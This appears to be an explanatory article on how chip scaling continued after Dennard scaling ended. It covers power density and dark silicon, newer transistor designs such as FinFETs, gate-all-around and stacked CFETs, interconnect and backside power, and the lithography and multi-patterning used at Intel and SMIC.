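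Industry projections from the early 2000s were wrong that leakage would overtake switching power by the end of the decade. One 2014 study, cited by Ho and colleagues, put leakage at under 2% of a processor's energy use. Leakage stayed below the projections in large part because chipmakers had more or less stopped lowering the threshold voltage, which also meant that the supply voltage barely fell.

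The voltage record fits this account. Chips ran at 5 volts from the 2 micrometre node to the 0.5 micrometre node because they had to work with the other parts of a computer. Horowitz and colleagues found that voltage then fell in step with feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, until it stalled at roughly 1.3 volts at the 130 nm node. Transistor counts rose tenfold in the decade before 2012, but supply voltage dropped only 30% (Hardavellas, *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon*, 2012). Under Dennard's rule, it would have dropped 68% for a chip of constant size.

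### The same shrink at a fixed voltage

It is easy to see what this does to a chip by working the κ = 1.4 example again. The power a circuit uses for switching is

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where frequency is how often it switches. The table compares three versions of the same shrink.

| | Voltage falls, clock 1.4× faster | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4× faster | Voltage fixed, clock unchanged |
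|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage² | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Transistors per mm² | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Power per mm² | 1 | 1.96 | 1.4 |

With the voltage fixed, a smaller transistor running at its new top speed uses as much power as the old one did, but twice as many fit in the same space, so power per unit area doubles every generation. Even if the clock speed stays the same, the chip produces 40% more heat per square millimetre because it has more transistors.

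Actual chips fell between the first two columns. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) reports that voltage dropped by about 15% a generation instead of the 30% Dennard's rule required. With voltage multiplied by 0.85 and the faster clock, the formula gives a rise in power density of about 42% a generation.

### The clock-speed plateau

Processors had been getting hotter well before the voltage stopped falling. Horowitz and colleagues found that clock speed had been roughly doubling with each generation, rather than rising by the factor of 1.4 assumed in the table's first column. The faster clocks and the years spent at 5 volts together raised power density 30-fold from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s.

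The extra speed came largely from pipelining, which splits each instruction into short stages so that less has to happen between clock pulses. The National Research Council found that the time between pulses fell from 60–90 times the delay of one simple gate at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 times in 2003–2004. That couldn't go on for much longer, since every stage has to do some useful work.

It was also an expensive way to gain speed. If Intel had made its 1989 processor, the 486, with the same manufacturing technology as the Pentium 4, the Pentium 4 would have been about six times as fast but would have used 23 times the power. By the early 2000s the fastest processors were approaching 130 watts, which the council called the physical limit for air cooling. (Graphics cards later went well past it, so it was probably more a limit on what people would put up with in a desktop computer.)

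Intel designed the Pentium 4 for high clock speeds and planned to raise them much further. In May 2004 it cancelled two successors, Tejas for desktops and Jayhawk for servers, and in October it dropped plans for a 4 GHz Pentium 4. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* attributes the cancellation of a 4 GHz project to its power density, which would have required awkward cooling.

Eight generations separate the 90 nm node of that Pentium 4 from the 5 nm node. If clock speeds had risen by a factor of 1.4 with each one, the chips of 2020 would have run at about 56 GHz. Apple's A14 ran at about 3 GHz. Desktop processors have since reached 6 GHz, but only in short bursts.

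To save energy, manufacturers began putting several processors, called cores, on each chip instead of one faster processor. Across Intel's designs from the 486 to the Pentium 4, power consumption rose as performance^1.73, after adjusting for better manufacturing. By that relationship, a core with half the performance needs only 30% of the power, so two such cores can do the same total work as the original for 60% of the power. Using several smaller cores also keeps most wires short, which helps with the wiring delays that Dennard's rule never fixed.

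The catch is that a program has to split its work between the cores. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a program can run in parallel on N cores, it speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

In lecture slides, the computer scientist John Hennessy (2020) plots how much faster a program runs when its work is split among up to 64 processors. With 64, it runs 39 times faster if 1% of the running time can't be split, but less than 9 times faster if 10% can't. Much ordinary software was written as a single sequence of steps, so its users saw progress slow sharply after 16 years in which single-processor performance had grown by more than 50% a year.

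### Dark silicon

Extra cores still need power, and the last column of the table above shows power per square millimetre rising by a factor of 1.4 each generation even at a constant clock speed. If the cooling doesn't improve, only 71% of the chip can run at full speed after one generation, 51% after two and 36% after three. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon".

The best-known estimate comes from Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*. They used data on 152 real processors to work out how much area and power a core of a given speed needs, and then used the industry roadmap's forecasts to model shrinking those cores. Their model limited the cores to a total of 125 watts and 111 mm², the same as in a four-core Intel chip of the time. It added cores until they reached either limit or more cores stopped helping, and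 then estimated how fast the chip would run 12 parallel programs.

At 22 nm, a projected 21% of the chip's area would have to stay dark, or powered off, and at 8 nm more than half. By 2024 the programs would run only 7.9 times as fast on average, whereas five doublings would have made them 32 times as fast. With more cautious transistor forecasts, the speedup was 3.5 times. For chips built like GPUs (graphics processors with many small cores), it was 2.7 times even with the optimistic forecasts.

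These percentages include all the area left over when the model stopped adding cores, sometimes because of heat and sometimes because the program couldn't use any more. They cover only the area set aside for cores, not the large caches, which use relatively little power for their size.

Within months, Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) disputed the idea in the title of their paper, *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) describes other choices for a designer who can't run the whole chip at full speed. One is to make a smaller, cheaper chip. Another is to "dim" the circuits, running more of them at a lower voltage and a slower clock.

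The third choice is to accept that part of the chip must stay dark and fill that area with specialised circuits, each idle until it is needed for its particular job. These can be 10 to 1,000 times as energy-efficient as a general-purpose core, and phone chips contain many of them. But they only help if the data is stored nearby. At the 45 nm node, adding two 16-bit numbers took 0.18 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching a number from main memory took 640. Making the addition more efficient therefore saves almost nothing if every operation requires a fetch from main memory.

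Whether half of every chip went dark is hard to check directly, because a dimmed circuit is neither fully on nor off and manufacturers don't publish the share of a chip they can run at once. Some of the model's inputs are easier to test. The roadmap's forecasts implied that a 3.06 GHz core would reach 11.8 GHz at 8 nm, which was far too high. The cautious forecasts implied 4.1 GHz, which was close.

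The model's power budget was too low, at least for large chips. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) collected specifications for 4,031 processors released since 2000. The power rating of top GPUs rose from about 150 watts to about 300 by around 2010–2012, then mostly stayed there. For most nodes, the GPUs analysed were rated at 1.2 to 1.8 watts per square millimetre, above the model's budget for cores, which works out at 1.1.

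The steady power density is weak evidence for Sun and colleagues' view that Dennard scaling broadly held until 7 nm, where the first eight GPUs ran unusually hot. A power rating is a limit that engineers design to, and they can meet it by lowering the voltage when demand is light or stopping the clock in idle circuits. The study credits both methods with keeping the trend going. We would expect the same flat trend if cooling set the limit and designers worked up to it.

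GPU clock speeds did keep rising after 2005, from around 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz by 2019. They had started well below the speeds at which the Pentium 4 had problems. The H100, released in 2022, runs at 1.83 GHz, so that increase seems to have ended too.

The 2.7-fold forecast for GPU-like chips looks much too low for the work that GPUs now do. Sun and colleagues found that the number of calculations a GPU could perform per watt doubled every three to four years. At that pace, it would grow 11- to 25-fold from 2010 to 2024. This figure measures peak arithmetic, while the forecast measures the running time of 12 programs that mostly suited ordinary processors. For programs that do thousands of calculations at once, as in graphics and AI, having many slow cores was much less of a handicap than the 2011 model suggested.

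## How were transistors redesigned so that they could keep shrinking?

Current enters a transistor's channel at one electrode, the source, and leaves at another, the drain. A third electrode, the gate, is supposed to set the height of the energy barrier between them. But the drain's voltage also creates an electric field. In a long channel this field fades before it reaches the barrier, but in a short one it lowers the barrier, and current leaks through a transistor that should be off.

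Engineers call this drain-induced barrier lowering and measure it by how far the threshold voltage falls for each volt on the drain. As a rule of thumb, leakage grows tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold falls, so a drop of 100 millivolts per volt is already serious. The gate's control also weakens, so cutting the current tenfold takes a larger change in gate voltage. Both are short-channel effects, and they depend largely on the transistor's geometry. *Enhancing Gate Control and Mitigating Short Channel Effects* (2025) describes transistors made of a metal oxide instead of silicon, with spiked source and drain electrodes. With channels of 20–25 nm, they behaved about as well as ordinary versions with channels of 70–80 nm.

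A standard approximation gives the distance over which the drain's influence fades:

λ = √(3 × t × d / n)

Here t is the thickness of the silicon channel, d is the thickness of a silicon dioxide insulator, and n is the number of sides that have a gate. The 3 reflects the different electrical properties of silicon and silicon dioxide. The gate has to be several times as long as λ. With a 5 nm channel and a 1 nm insulator, λ is 3.9 nm for a gate on one side and 1.9 nm for a gate on all four sides. To shorten the gate safely, a chipmaker therefore has to make the insulator or the channel thinner, or put the gate on more sides.

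The table gives the gains that manufacturers reported for the main redesigns.

| Redesign | Node | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | Intel 90 nm | 10% more current in n-type transistors, 25% more in p-type | The same transistors without strain |
| High-k insulator and metal gate | Intel 45 nm | Over 20% faster switching, or a fifth of the source-to-drain leakage | Intel 65 nm |
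| FinFET | Intel 22 nm | Up to 37% faster at low voltage, or less than half the power at the same speed | Intel 32 nm |
| Gate-all-around | Samsung 3 nm | 23% faster; up to 45% less power | Samsung 5 nm |

Only the first row isolates the redesign. The others compare whole generations, so they include the benefit of smaller dimensions.

### Strained silicon and high-k insulators

Strained silicon let charge move more easily through the channel, so the transistor carried more current at the same voltage, but it did not improve the gate's control of the channel. In p-type transistors, Intel etched away the silicon at both ends of the channel and filled the gaps with silicon-germanium. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so the new material squeezed the channel, and positive charge moved over 50% more easily. Electrons move more easily through stretched silicon, so Intel covered the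 n-type transistors with a film that stretched the channel, and electrons moved about 20% more easily. Current rose by less than these percentages because other factors, such as contact resistance, also limited it.

The silicon dioxide insulator was a more urgent problem. At the 90 nm node it was only 1.2 nm thick, and electrons were tunnelling through it. A gate's control over the channel depends on the insulator's k, a measure of its response to an electric field, divided by the insulator's thickness. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9. At 45 nm, Intel replaced most of it with a hafnium-based material whose k is several times higher, so the layer could be thicker and still give the gate more control. In a laboratory transistor described in *Scaling Two-Dimensional Semiconductor Nanoribbons for High-Performance Electronics* (2026), for example, 3.5 nm of hafnium oxide gives the gate as much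 control as about 0.9 nm of silicon dioxide would. Tunnelling falls exponentially as the insulator gets thicker, and Intel reported that leakage through it fell more than tenfold.

The gate also had to change from silicon to metal. When a transistor with a silicon gate switches on, the part of the gate next to the insulator loses its mobile charge and acts as a little extra insulation. Silicon gates also interacted badly with hafnium oxide, which made the threshold voltage hard to set. Metal gates solved both problems.

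### From fins to sheets

In a flat transistor, the gate covers only the top of the channel, and current can leak along a deeper path where the drain has more influence than the gate. A FinFET removes this path by making the channel a thin upright fin, with the gate on both sides and across the top. At Intel's 22 nm node the fin was 8 nm wide, so no part of the channel was more than 4 nm from the gate. The transistor turned off more sharply, which let Intel lower the threshold voltage without adding leakage, and performance therefore improved most at low supply voltages.

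Fins also fit more channel width into a given area. Current flows near the surfaces that face the gate, which are the fin's two sides and its top, so a fin 34 nm tall and 8 nm wide has an effective width of 34 + 34 + 8 = 76 nm. The fins were 60 nm apart, which gives about 1.3 nm of channel width for each nanometre of chip width. At the 14 nm node, Intel made the fins 42 nm tall and 42 nm apart, which raised the ratio to about 2.2.

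According to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a newsletter article, fins can only get so tall, and they interfere with one another when packed too closely. Each transistor must also have a whole number of fins, so a designer can choose two or three but nothing in between.

Gate-all-around transistors replace the upright fin with a stack of horizontal sheets. Manufacturers grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etch away the silicon-germanium, and fill the gaps with insulator and gate metal, so that the gate surrounds every sheet. Designers can make the sheets wide for speed or narrow to save power. IBM (2017) announced the first process for building these transistors, developed with Samsung and GlobalFoundries. Samsung put them into production at its 3 nm node, and TSMC and Intel followed in the 2 nm generation.

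The thickness of the sheets limits how short the gate can be. IBM's group reached a gate length of about 12 nm by thinning the silicon to 5 nm, according to *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node* (Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Belgian chip research centre imec. Intel later made a transistor with a 6 nm gate, but Dave Lammers reported in *Semiconductor Digest* that charge scattered off the surfaces of sheets thinner than 3 nm, which degraded the current.

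The drain still affects the channel even when the gate surrounds it. *Gate-Drain Leakage Enhanced by Drain-Induced Dielectric Barrier Lowering* (2026) describes simulations of a gate-all-around transistor in which raising the drain voltage from 0.05 to 0.7 volts lowered the barrier in the channel. The higher voltage lowered the barrier between the gate and the drain even more, which opened another path for leakage.

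Space between the sheets is also tight. A chip needs transistors with several different threshold voltages, and manufacturers used to set them by varying the thickness or composition of the gate metal. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes adding lanthanum atoms inside the insulator instead, which takes up almost no room. In a test device, this shifted the threshold by about 30 millivolts.

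### Why the wires became slow

Faster transistors are little help if signals spend most of their time in the wires. The delay along a wire depends on its resistance times its capacitance. If a wire crossing a chip of fixed size shrinks to 0.7 of its former width and height, its cross-section halves and its resistance doubles. Its capacitance barely changes, because the wire is thinner but closer to its neighbours. The delay therefore doubles, while the transistors get about 1.4 times faster. Designers limit this delay by keeping long wires thick and placing amplifying circuits along them, but this uses more area and power.

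Two changes of material reduced the delay in the wires. Copper, which IBM introduced in the 1990s, has over a third less resistance than aluminium. Low-k insulators reduced the capacitance between wires. Gates need an insulator that responds strongly to the electric field, but between wires a strong response only means more charge to move. Changing from silicon dioxide (k = 3.9) to a carbon-doped version (k of about 3) reduces capacitance by nearly a quarter. Together, copper and the new insulator roughly halve the delay.

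Very thin copper wires lose much of this advantage. Electrons in copper travel about 40 nm between collisions, so in a narrower wire they keep hitting the sides and the boundaries between crystal grains. Copper also needs a lining to stop its atoms from drifting into the insulator, and the lining conducts poorly. With a 2 nm lining on each side, a 14 nm wire has 10 nm of copper across its width, and an 8 nm wire has only 4 nm.

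Ruthenium is the leading replacement for copper. It conducts worse in bulk, but its resistance rises less as wires get thinner. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) reviews results from the 2025 International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a leading transistor conference. Samsung aligned the crystal grains in ruthenium wires with a cross-section of 300 nm², which cut their resistance by 46%. An imec team made two connected layers of ruthenium wiring at a 16 nm pitch, with a yield above 80%.

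### Power from the back of the wafer

Chips have traditionally received power from the same side as their signals. In an advanced chip, the current may pass through 15 or more layers of metal before it reaches a transistor. It loses voltage on the way, which slows the transistor, and the power wires take up space that signal wires could use. Backside power delivery moves the power wires beneath the transistors. The factory builds the transistors and signal wiring, bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer, grinds away nearly all the silicon behind the transistors and adds the power wiring there.

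Intel tested power delivery from the back of the chip in 2023, using its existing FinFETs, and reported a 6% higher clock speed and over 30% less voltage droop. Samsung has compared front and back delivery on its 2 nm process. *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁* (권, 2026), a Korean news report, says that back delivery made circuits 8% faster or cut their power use by 15%.

TSMC's version connects directly to the source and drain from below, which is harder to make but saves more space. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) reports that A16, the first TSMC process to use it, offers 8–10% more speed or 15–20% less power than the preceding 2 nm process, and 8–10% more density. A16 also has improved transistors, so not all of the gain comes from the wiring.

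### Shrinking the layout

Changing the layout of circuits has become an important way to keep density rising. In design-technology co-optimisation, chip designers and process engineers change the layout and the manufacturing process together. In TSMC's 5 nm process, for example, logic built from two-fin cells is about 1.5 times as dense as logic built from three-fin cells. Taller fins help make up for the missing fin because each carries more current.

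The height of a standard cell is usually given in tracks, the number of wires at the tightest pitch that would fit across it. imec's 2026 roadmap runs from today's 2 nm generation through A14, A10, A7, A5, A3 and A2. The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, and these names match no physical dimension either. Always Be Curious gives the planned cell sizes, which we can use to calculate the area of a NAND gate three gate pitches wide.

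| | 2 nm generation | A3 | Density gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 48 nm | 39 nm | 1.23× |
| Height of one track | 22 nm | 16.7 nm | 1.32× |
| Tracks per cell | 6 | 3 | 2× |
| Cell height | 132 nm | 50 nm | 2.64× |
| Area of the NAND cell | 19,000 nm² | 5,850 nm² | 3.25× |

Finer pitches alone would increase density by a factor of only 1.6. Removing half the tracks provides the other factor of 2. Gate pitch has little room left to shrink. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it levels off at around 42 nm after A10.

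To remove tracks, designers have to find space that the cell can do without. Moving the power wiring to the back of the chip frees some. Another design, the forksheet, puts an insulating wall between neighbouring transistors so that they can be closer together. The gap between the n-type and p-type transistors is harder to remove because they are side by side and need different materials.

A shorter cell also has less room for the channel, so its transistors carry less current, while much of the unwanted capacitance around them remains. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations of a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters whose output flips at a rate that indicates the circuit's speed. The aim was to match the speed of the 2 nm generation in smaller cells. At A7, reducing the capacitance around the gate was enough. A5 also needed forksheets, and A3 needed silicon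 crystals oriented differently for the n-type and p-type channels, which raised the current by up to 20%. Even if all these changes work, the circuits in this part of the roadmap will be smaller but only about as fast as those of the 2 nm generation.

### Stacking the n-type and p-type transistors

The simulated cells were complementary field-effect transistors (CFETs). All these chips use field-effect transistors, but a CFET stacks the n-type and p-type transistors, in either order, so the cell's height no longer includes a gap between them. Stacking doesn't halve a circuit's area, because signals still need tracks and the lower transistor needs connections. Intel's experiments point to a reduction of 30–50%, according to Always Be Curious.

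There are two ways to build a CFET. In the monolithic approach, the factory grows all the layers first and then etches both transistors in one tall, narrow structure. This stays close to existing methods, but it is hard to etch such a structure cleanly and deposit different materials at different depths. In the sequential approach, the factory makes the transistors separately, bonding wafers together along the way. Each step is easier, but there are more steps, and flipping and bonding distorts the wafers, which makes the two transistors difficult to align.

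In the sequential approach, heat from making the second transistor can also ruin the first. IBM's entry in the 2026 VLSI highlights reports p-type transistors that withstand more than 900 °C. After IBM built an n-type transistor above them, a change of about 70 millivolts was still enough to change their current tenfold, close to the room-temperature minimum of 60.

Chipmakers have quickly built working circuits from CFETs. TSMC showed its first CFETs in 2023, with a gate pitch of 48 nm, according to SemiWiki. It showed an inverter a year later. At IEDM 2025 it presented a 101-stage ring oscillator and a very small memory cell, according to EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025). In June 2026, Intel presented inverters with a gate pitch of 45 nm that worked at supply voltages down to 0.3 volts. Samsung reached a gate pitch of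 42 nm, with three sheets in each transistor.

These circuits are still tiny, and getting billions of stacked transistors to work is much harder. In 2026 imec improved the connection to the bottom transistor, which increased its current fivefold and raised the share of working devices from 45% to 85%. If failures are independent, only about 4% of circuits with 20 such transistors would work (0.85²⁰).

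IBM has proposed a variant with staggered transistors, like bricks in a wall. IBM's *What is a nanostack?* projects nearly twice the density of its 2 nm technology, with 70% less energy use and a 50% speedup. The working circuit described in the announcement (IBM, 2026) is a single inverter. IBM is still working on making the bonding layer conduct heat better and on ways to inspect buried transistors.

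Stacking more than two levels of transistors may not help much. *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic* (2026) compares four levels with two. Connections to the buried levels require holes up to 40 times as deep as they are wide, and these connections add resistance and capacitance that reduce performance. Better use of two levels looks more promising. The flip FET, which puts one transistor on each side of the wafer, can connect to wiring on both sides. In *Design Optimization of Flip FET Standard Cells with Dual-sided Pins* (2025), 2.5-track flip FET cells were on average 35.6% smaller than three-track CFET cells.

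The expected date for CFETs has slipped. In mid-2026 imec's roadmap placed them at the A7 generation, around 2033. In November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said that commercial use would not come until the A5 generation in 2036, according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The report added that no manufacturer had announced a date for mass production.

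### Channels a few atoms thick

Silicon sheets thinner than about 3 nm conduct poorly, but some other materials, which engineers call two-dimensional, naturally form much thinner sheets. A single layer of molybdenum disulphide is three atoms, or 0.7 nm, thick. In simulations by Xi and colleagues, a silicon sheet 4.5 nm thick worked with gates as short as about 12 nm, and a single layer of molybdenum disulphide worked with gates as short as about 4 nm. The formula for λ gives a similar result from thickness alone: 12 × √(0.7 / 4.5) = 4.7 nm.

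Laboratories have usually made these transistors a few at a time, with large contacts. In June 2026, imec, TSMC and the lithography company ASML presented n-type and p-type versions made on a standard 300 mm wafer, with a gate pitch of 50 nm and channels as short as 28 nm. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026) reports that 94% of them worked, meaning that they carried more than 100,000 times as much current when on as when off. The p-type devices, which usually perform worse, came close to the best laboratory results.

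Getting current into the channel is harder. Manufacturers lower the resistance of silicon contacts by firing dopant atoms into them, but that would wreck a layer three atoms thick. The metal therefore has to touch the sheet directly, and an energy barrier usually forms where they meet. Wong and colleagues say products need contacts below 100 ohm-micrometres (resistance multiplied by contact width) at low voltage. Many good published results used higher voltages.

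The best contact also differs between n-type and p-type transistors. In simulations from *Ab Initio Transfer Length Method Simulations of Tunneling Limits in 2D Semiconductors* (2026), the best contact for n-type transistors had the metal on top of the sheet, while the best for p-type had the metal touching only the sheet's edge. The best metal also differed, which would complicate manufacturing.

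Contacts may even cancel the advantage of a thinner channel. Xi and colleagues added up the smallest gate pitch they thought possible at A2, the last generation on imec's roadmap:

- For silicon, a 10 nm gate, two 5 nm spacers and a 16 nm contact make 36 nm.
- For a two-dimensional channel, the gate and spacers are the same size. The contact needs a 10 nm trench, plus 3 nm on each side where the sheet sticks out into the metal, so it also takes 16 nm and the total is again 36 nm.

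This result depends on both materials having a 10 nm gate, but the main attraction of two-dimensional channels is that they allow shorter gates. A 4 nm gate would reduce the pitch to 30 nm, but the 2 nm of insulator on the gate's sidewalls and the 8 nm of metal that the study allows would have to fit into the smaller space.

The same study simulated complete circuits, using a contact resistance of 42 ohm-micrometres, described there as the best yet achieved. In the basic design, only 7 nm of the 42 nm cell height was left for the channel. The total capacitance was about six times that of the channel, and the circuit ran at less than half the target speed. The best layout reached about 90% of the target speed, and reached 100% only when the contacts were assumed to have no resistance.

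Transistors on the same chip also have to be nearly identical, or some will leak while others switch too slowly. The nanoribbon study tested 48 molybdenum disulphide transistors, the smallest with channels and contacts each about 30 nm long. They behaved consistently by the standards of the field but still varied more than silicon transistors. Processing can tear the sheets or leave atoms missing. Wong and colleagues point out that thicker sheets are sturdier but often grow with patches of different thickness, which conduct differently.

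## How does lithography print such small patterns?

To make these transistors, factories have to print billions of lines and holes on a modern chip. Many are only a few tens of nanometres apart, and each layer has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres.

In a lithography machine, a plate called a mask holds the pattern for one layer, and a lens projects it onto the resist at a quarter of its size. The machine exposes one rectangle of the wafer, moves the wafer along and exposes the next. The largest rectangle it can expose is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², so a die normally can't be bigger than that. Engineers call this the reticle limit, since "reticle" is another word for mask.

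### The resolution formula

A mask with evenly spaced lines splits light into several beams. One goes straight on, and the others leave at an angle on either side. The straight beam alone would light the wafer evenly, so to print the lines, the lens has to collect at least two beams, which interfere on the wafer to form bright and dark stripes. Finer patterns spread the beams further apart, and once the lens can collect only one of them, the pattern disappears.

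Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. In air, it is the sine of the steepest angle the lens accepts. For a pattern of pitch p (measured at the wafer) and light of wavelength λ, the sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by λ/p. When the straight beam passes through the middle of the lens, the next beam gets in only if λ/p is no more than NA, so the smallest half-pitch is 0.5 × λ/NA. Engineers can tilt the light so that one beam passes through one edge of the lens and its neighbour through the opposite edge. The sines can then differ by up to 2 × NA, which reduces the smallest half-pitch to 0.25 × λ/NA.

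The general formula, a form of the Rayleigh equation, is

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / NA

where k₁ depends on the illumination, the mask, the resist and the rest of the process. imec's *High NA EUV lithography* describes chipmakers pushing k₁ as close as they can to its physical limit of 0.25. No improvement in resist or processing can get a single exposure of regular lines below that, because the light reaching the wafer no longer contains the pattern.

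Chipmakers have improved all three terms. Projection machines of the late 1970s used 436 nm light from mercury lamps, with an NA of about 0.28 and a k₁ of about 0.8, which gives a half-pitch of 1.25 micrometres. The industry moved to another mercury wavelength, 365 nm, and then to lasers at 248 and 193 nm. It tried 157 nm next but gave up, partly because the lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride, which was hard to produce in good enough quality.

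Instead, manufacturers put a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Strictly, NA is the sine of the angle multiplied by the refractive index of the material the light passes through just before the wafer. In air, NA can't exceed 1, and the practical maximum was about 0.93. Water has an index of 1.44 at this wavelength, which allowed immersion machines to reach an NA of 1.35. From the late 1970s to these immersion machines, shorter wavelengths reduced the half-pitch by a factor of 2.3, lower k₁ by a factor of 2.7 and higher NA by a factor of 4.8.

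Much of the improvement in k₁ came from computing. Close to the resolution limit, corners print rounded and the ends of lines print too short. Optical proximity correction (OPC) software distorts the shapes on the mask so that the blurred image is close to the intended design. Patel and Koch (2025) explain in their lithography conference review, *High-NA is Here (for R&D)*, that engineers normally calibrate this software by printing wafers on the actual machine, because the errors depend on the resist and the etching as well as the optics. Masks also carry assist features, which are shapes too small to print that help neighbouring shapes stay sharp when the focus drifts.

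Inverse lithography starts from the pattern wanted on the wafer and calculates the best mask for it, often with curved shapes that look little like the design. It can sometimes reduce the number of exposures a layer needs from several to one, according to a software executive in *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, a Semiconductor Engineering panel discussion.

The table works out the formula for the three kinds of machine that print the finest layers today.

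| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.25 | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.3 | Pitch at k₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 43 nm | 86 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 12 nm | 25 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 7 nm | 15 nm |

In practice, the EUV machines' resolution is slightly worse than the values in the k₁ = 0.3 column. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* gives their single-exposure resolutions as 13 and 8 nm, which correspond to k₁ values of 0.32 and 0.33.

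### Printing one layer in several steps

The tightest wires in TSMC's 5 nm process have a pitch of 28 nm. At its limit, an immersion machine can print a pitch of about 80 nm in one exposure. To print finer patterns with it, factories use multi-patterning, which has two main kinds.

The simpler kind of multiple patterning splits the pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every other line, then coats the wafer with fresh resist and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Any misalignment between the exposures makes some gaps too narrow and others too wide. If the lines are meant to be 20 nm apart, a 3 nm error leaves gaps of 17 and 23 nm.

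Self-aligned double patterning avoids that error by exposing the lines only once. The factory prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' sides. It then removes the temporary lines, leaving two thin walls of film for each one, which halves the pitch to 40 nm. Repeating the process on these walls gives quadruple patterning and a pitch of 20 nm.

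However, the walls are all the same width and form closed loops around the temporary lines. Factories need extra masks, aligned with the walls, to cut the loops into separate wires and to add any wider ones. The method also works best with parallel lines, and imec notes that from the mid-to-late 2000s designers ran the wires in each critical layer in only one direction. Connecting a wire to its neighbour therefore means going through another layer, which adds cost and makes the path longer.

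Multi-patterning also takes time, because every extra mask requires more coating, etching, cleaning and inspection. Patel and Koch describe a metal layer at Intel that took three EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps. Aki Fujimura of the mask-software company D2S told Semiconductor Engineering that some chips needed over 100 masks before EUV.

### Intel's 10 nm delay

Intel designed its 10 nm process for immersion machines, with a tightest metal pitch of 36 nm. Double patterning can't print pitches below about 40 nm, so the tightest wires needed quadruple patterning. Intel had planned to ship 10 nm chips in about 2016 but didn't reach high volume until 2019. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors in 2018 that some features took up to five or six patterning steps.

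Intel's reluctance to adopt EUV, which *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) blames for the delay, can't be the whole explanation. Techzine similarly reports that TSMC took customers from Intel by adopting EUV early, but TSMC's first 7 nm process, which was about as dense as Intel's, reached volume production in 2018 without EUV. TSMC had stopped at a metal pitch of 40 nm, which double patterning could just manage.

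Intel also aimed for about 2.7 times the density of its 14 nm process, where a new generation normally doubles density, and it introduced cobalt wiring and moved the gate contacts at the same time. Multi-patterning made each of these changes riskier because the extra steps gave each wafer more chances to fail and made engineers wait longer to find out what went wrong.

### China's advanced chips without EUV

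Export controls bar Chinese foundries from buying EUV machines, so they have had to keep using multi-patterning. The most advanced Chinese process in production is N+3, from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest foundry. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined slices of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, under an electron microscope.

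The tightest metal pitch measured in SMIC's N+3 process is 32.5 nm, about 10% smaller than in Intel's newest laptop processors. That doesn't put SMIC ahead, because Intel delivers power through the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires. In logic density, N+3 roughly matches TSMC's N6, a revision of its 7 nm process. Both have a gate pitch of 57 nm, and SMIC's cells are 228 nm tall, while TSMC's are 240 nm. According to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, the process is still well short of the 5 nm processes from TSMC and Samsung.

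SMIC seems to have used quadruple patterning to make the fins, reducing the line pitch from 128 nm to 32 nm. An immersion machine can easily print the initial 128 nm pitch. If the initial pitch were 80 nm, the same method would give 20 nm, which is finer than the wires in TSMC's 5 nm process. So the resolution formula doesn't rule out a 5 nm-class process without EUV. The obstacles are alignment, the number of steps and yield. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says quadruple patterning is generally the limit of what immersion machines can do economically.

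SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so the evidence is indirect. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts that N+3 can make a production-quality phone chip but expects low yields on the much larger chips in AI data centres. The Kirin 9030 phone chip has an area of about 140 mm², while the largest AI chips are about 800 mm², or 5.7 times as large. If 70% of the phone chips work and defects fall at random, only 0.7^5.7, or 13%, of those AI chips would be free of defects. Manufacturers can rescue some of the rest by switching off the faulty parts, but the loss is still severe.

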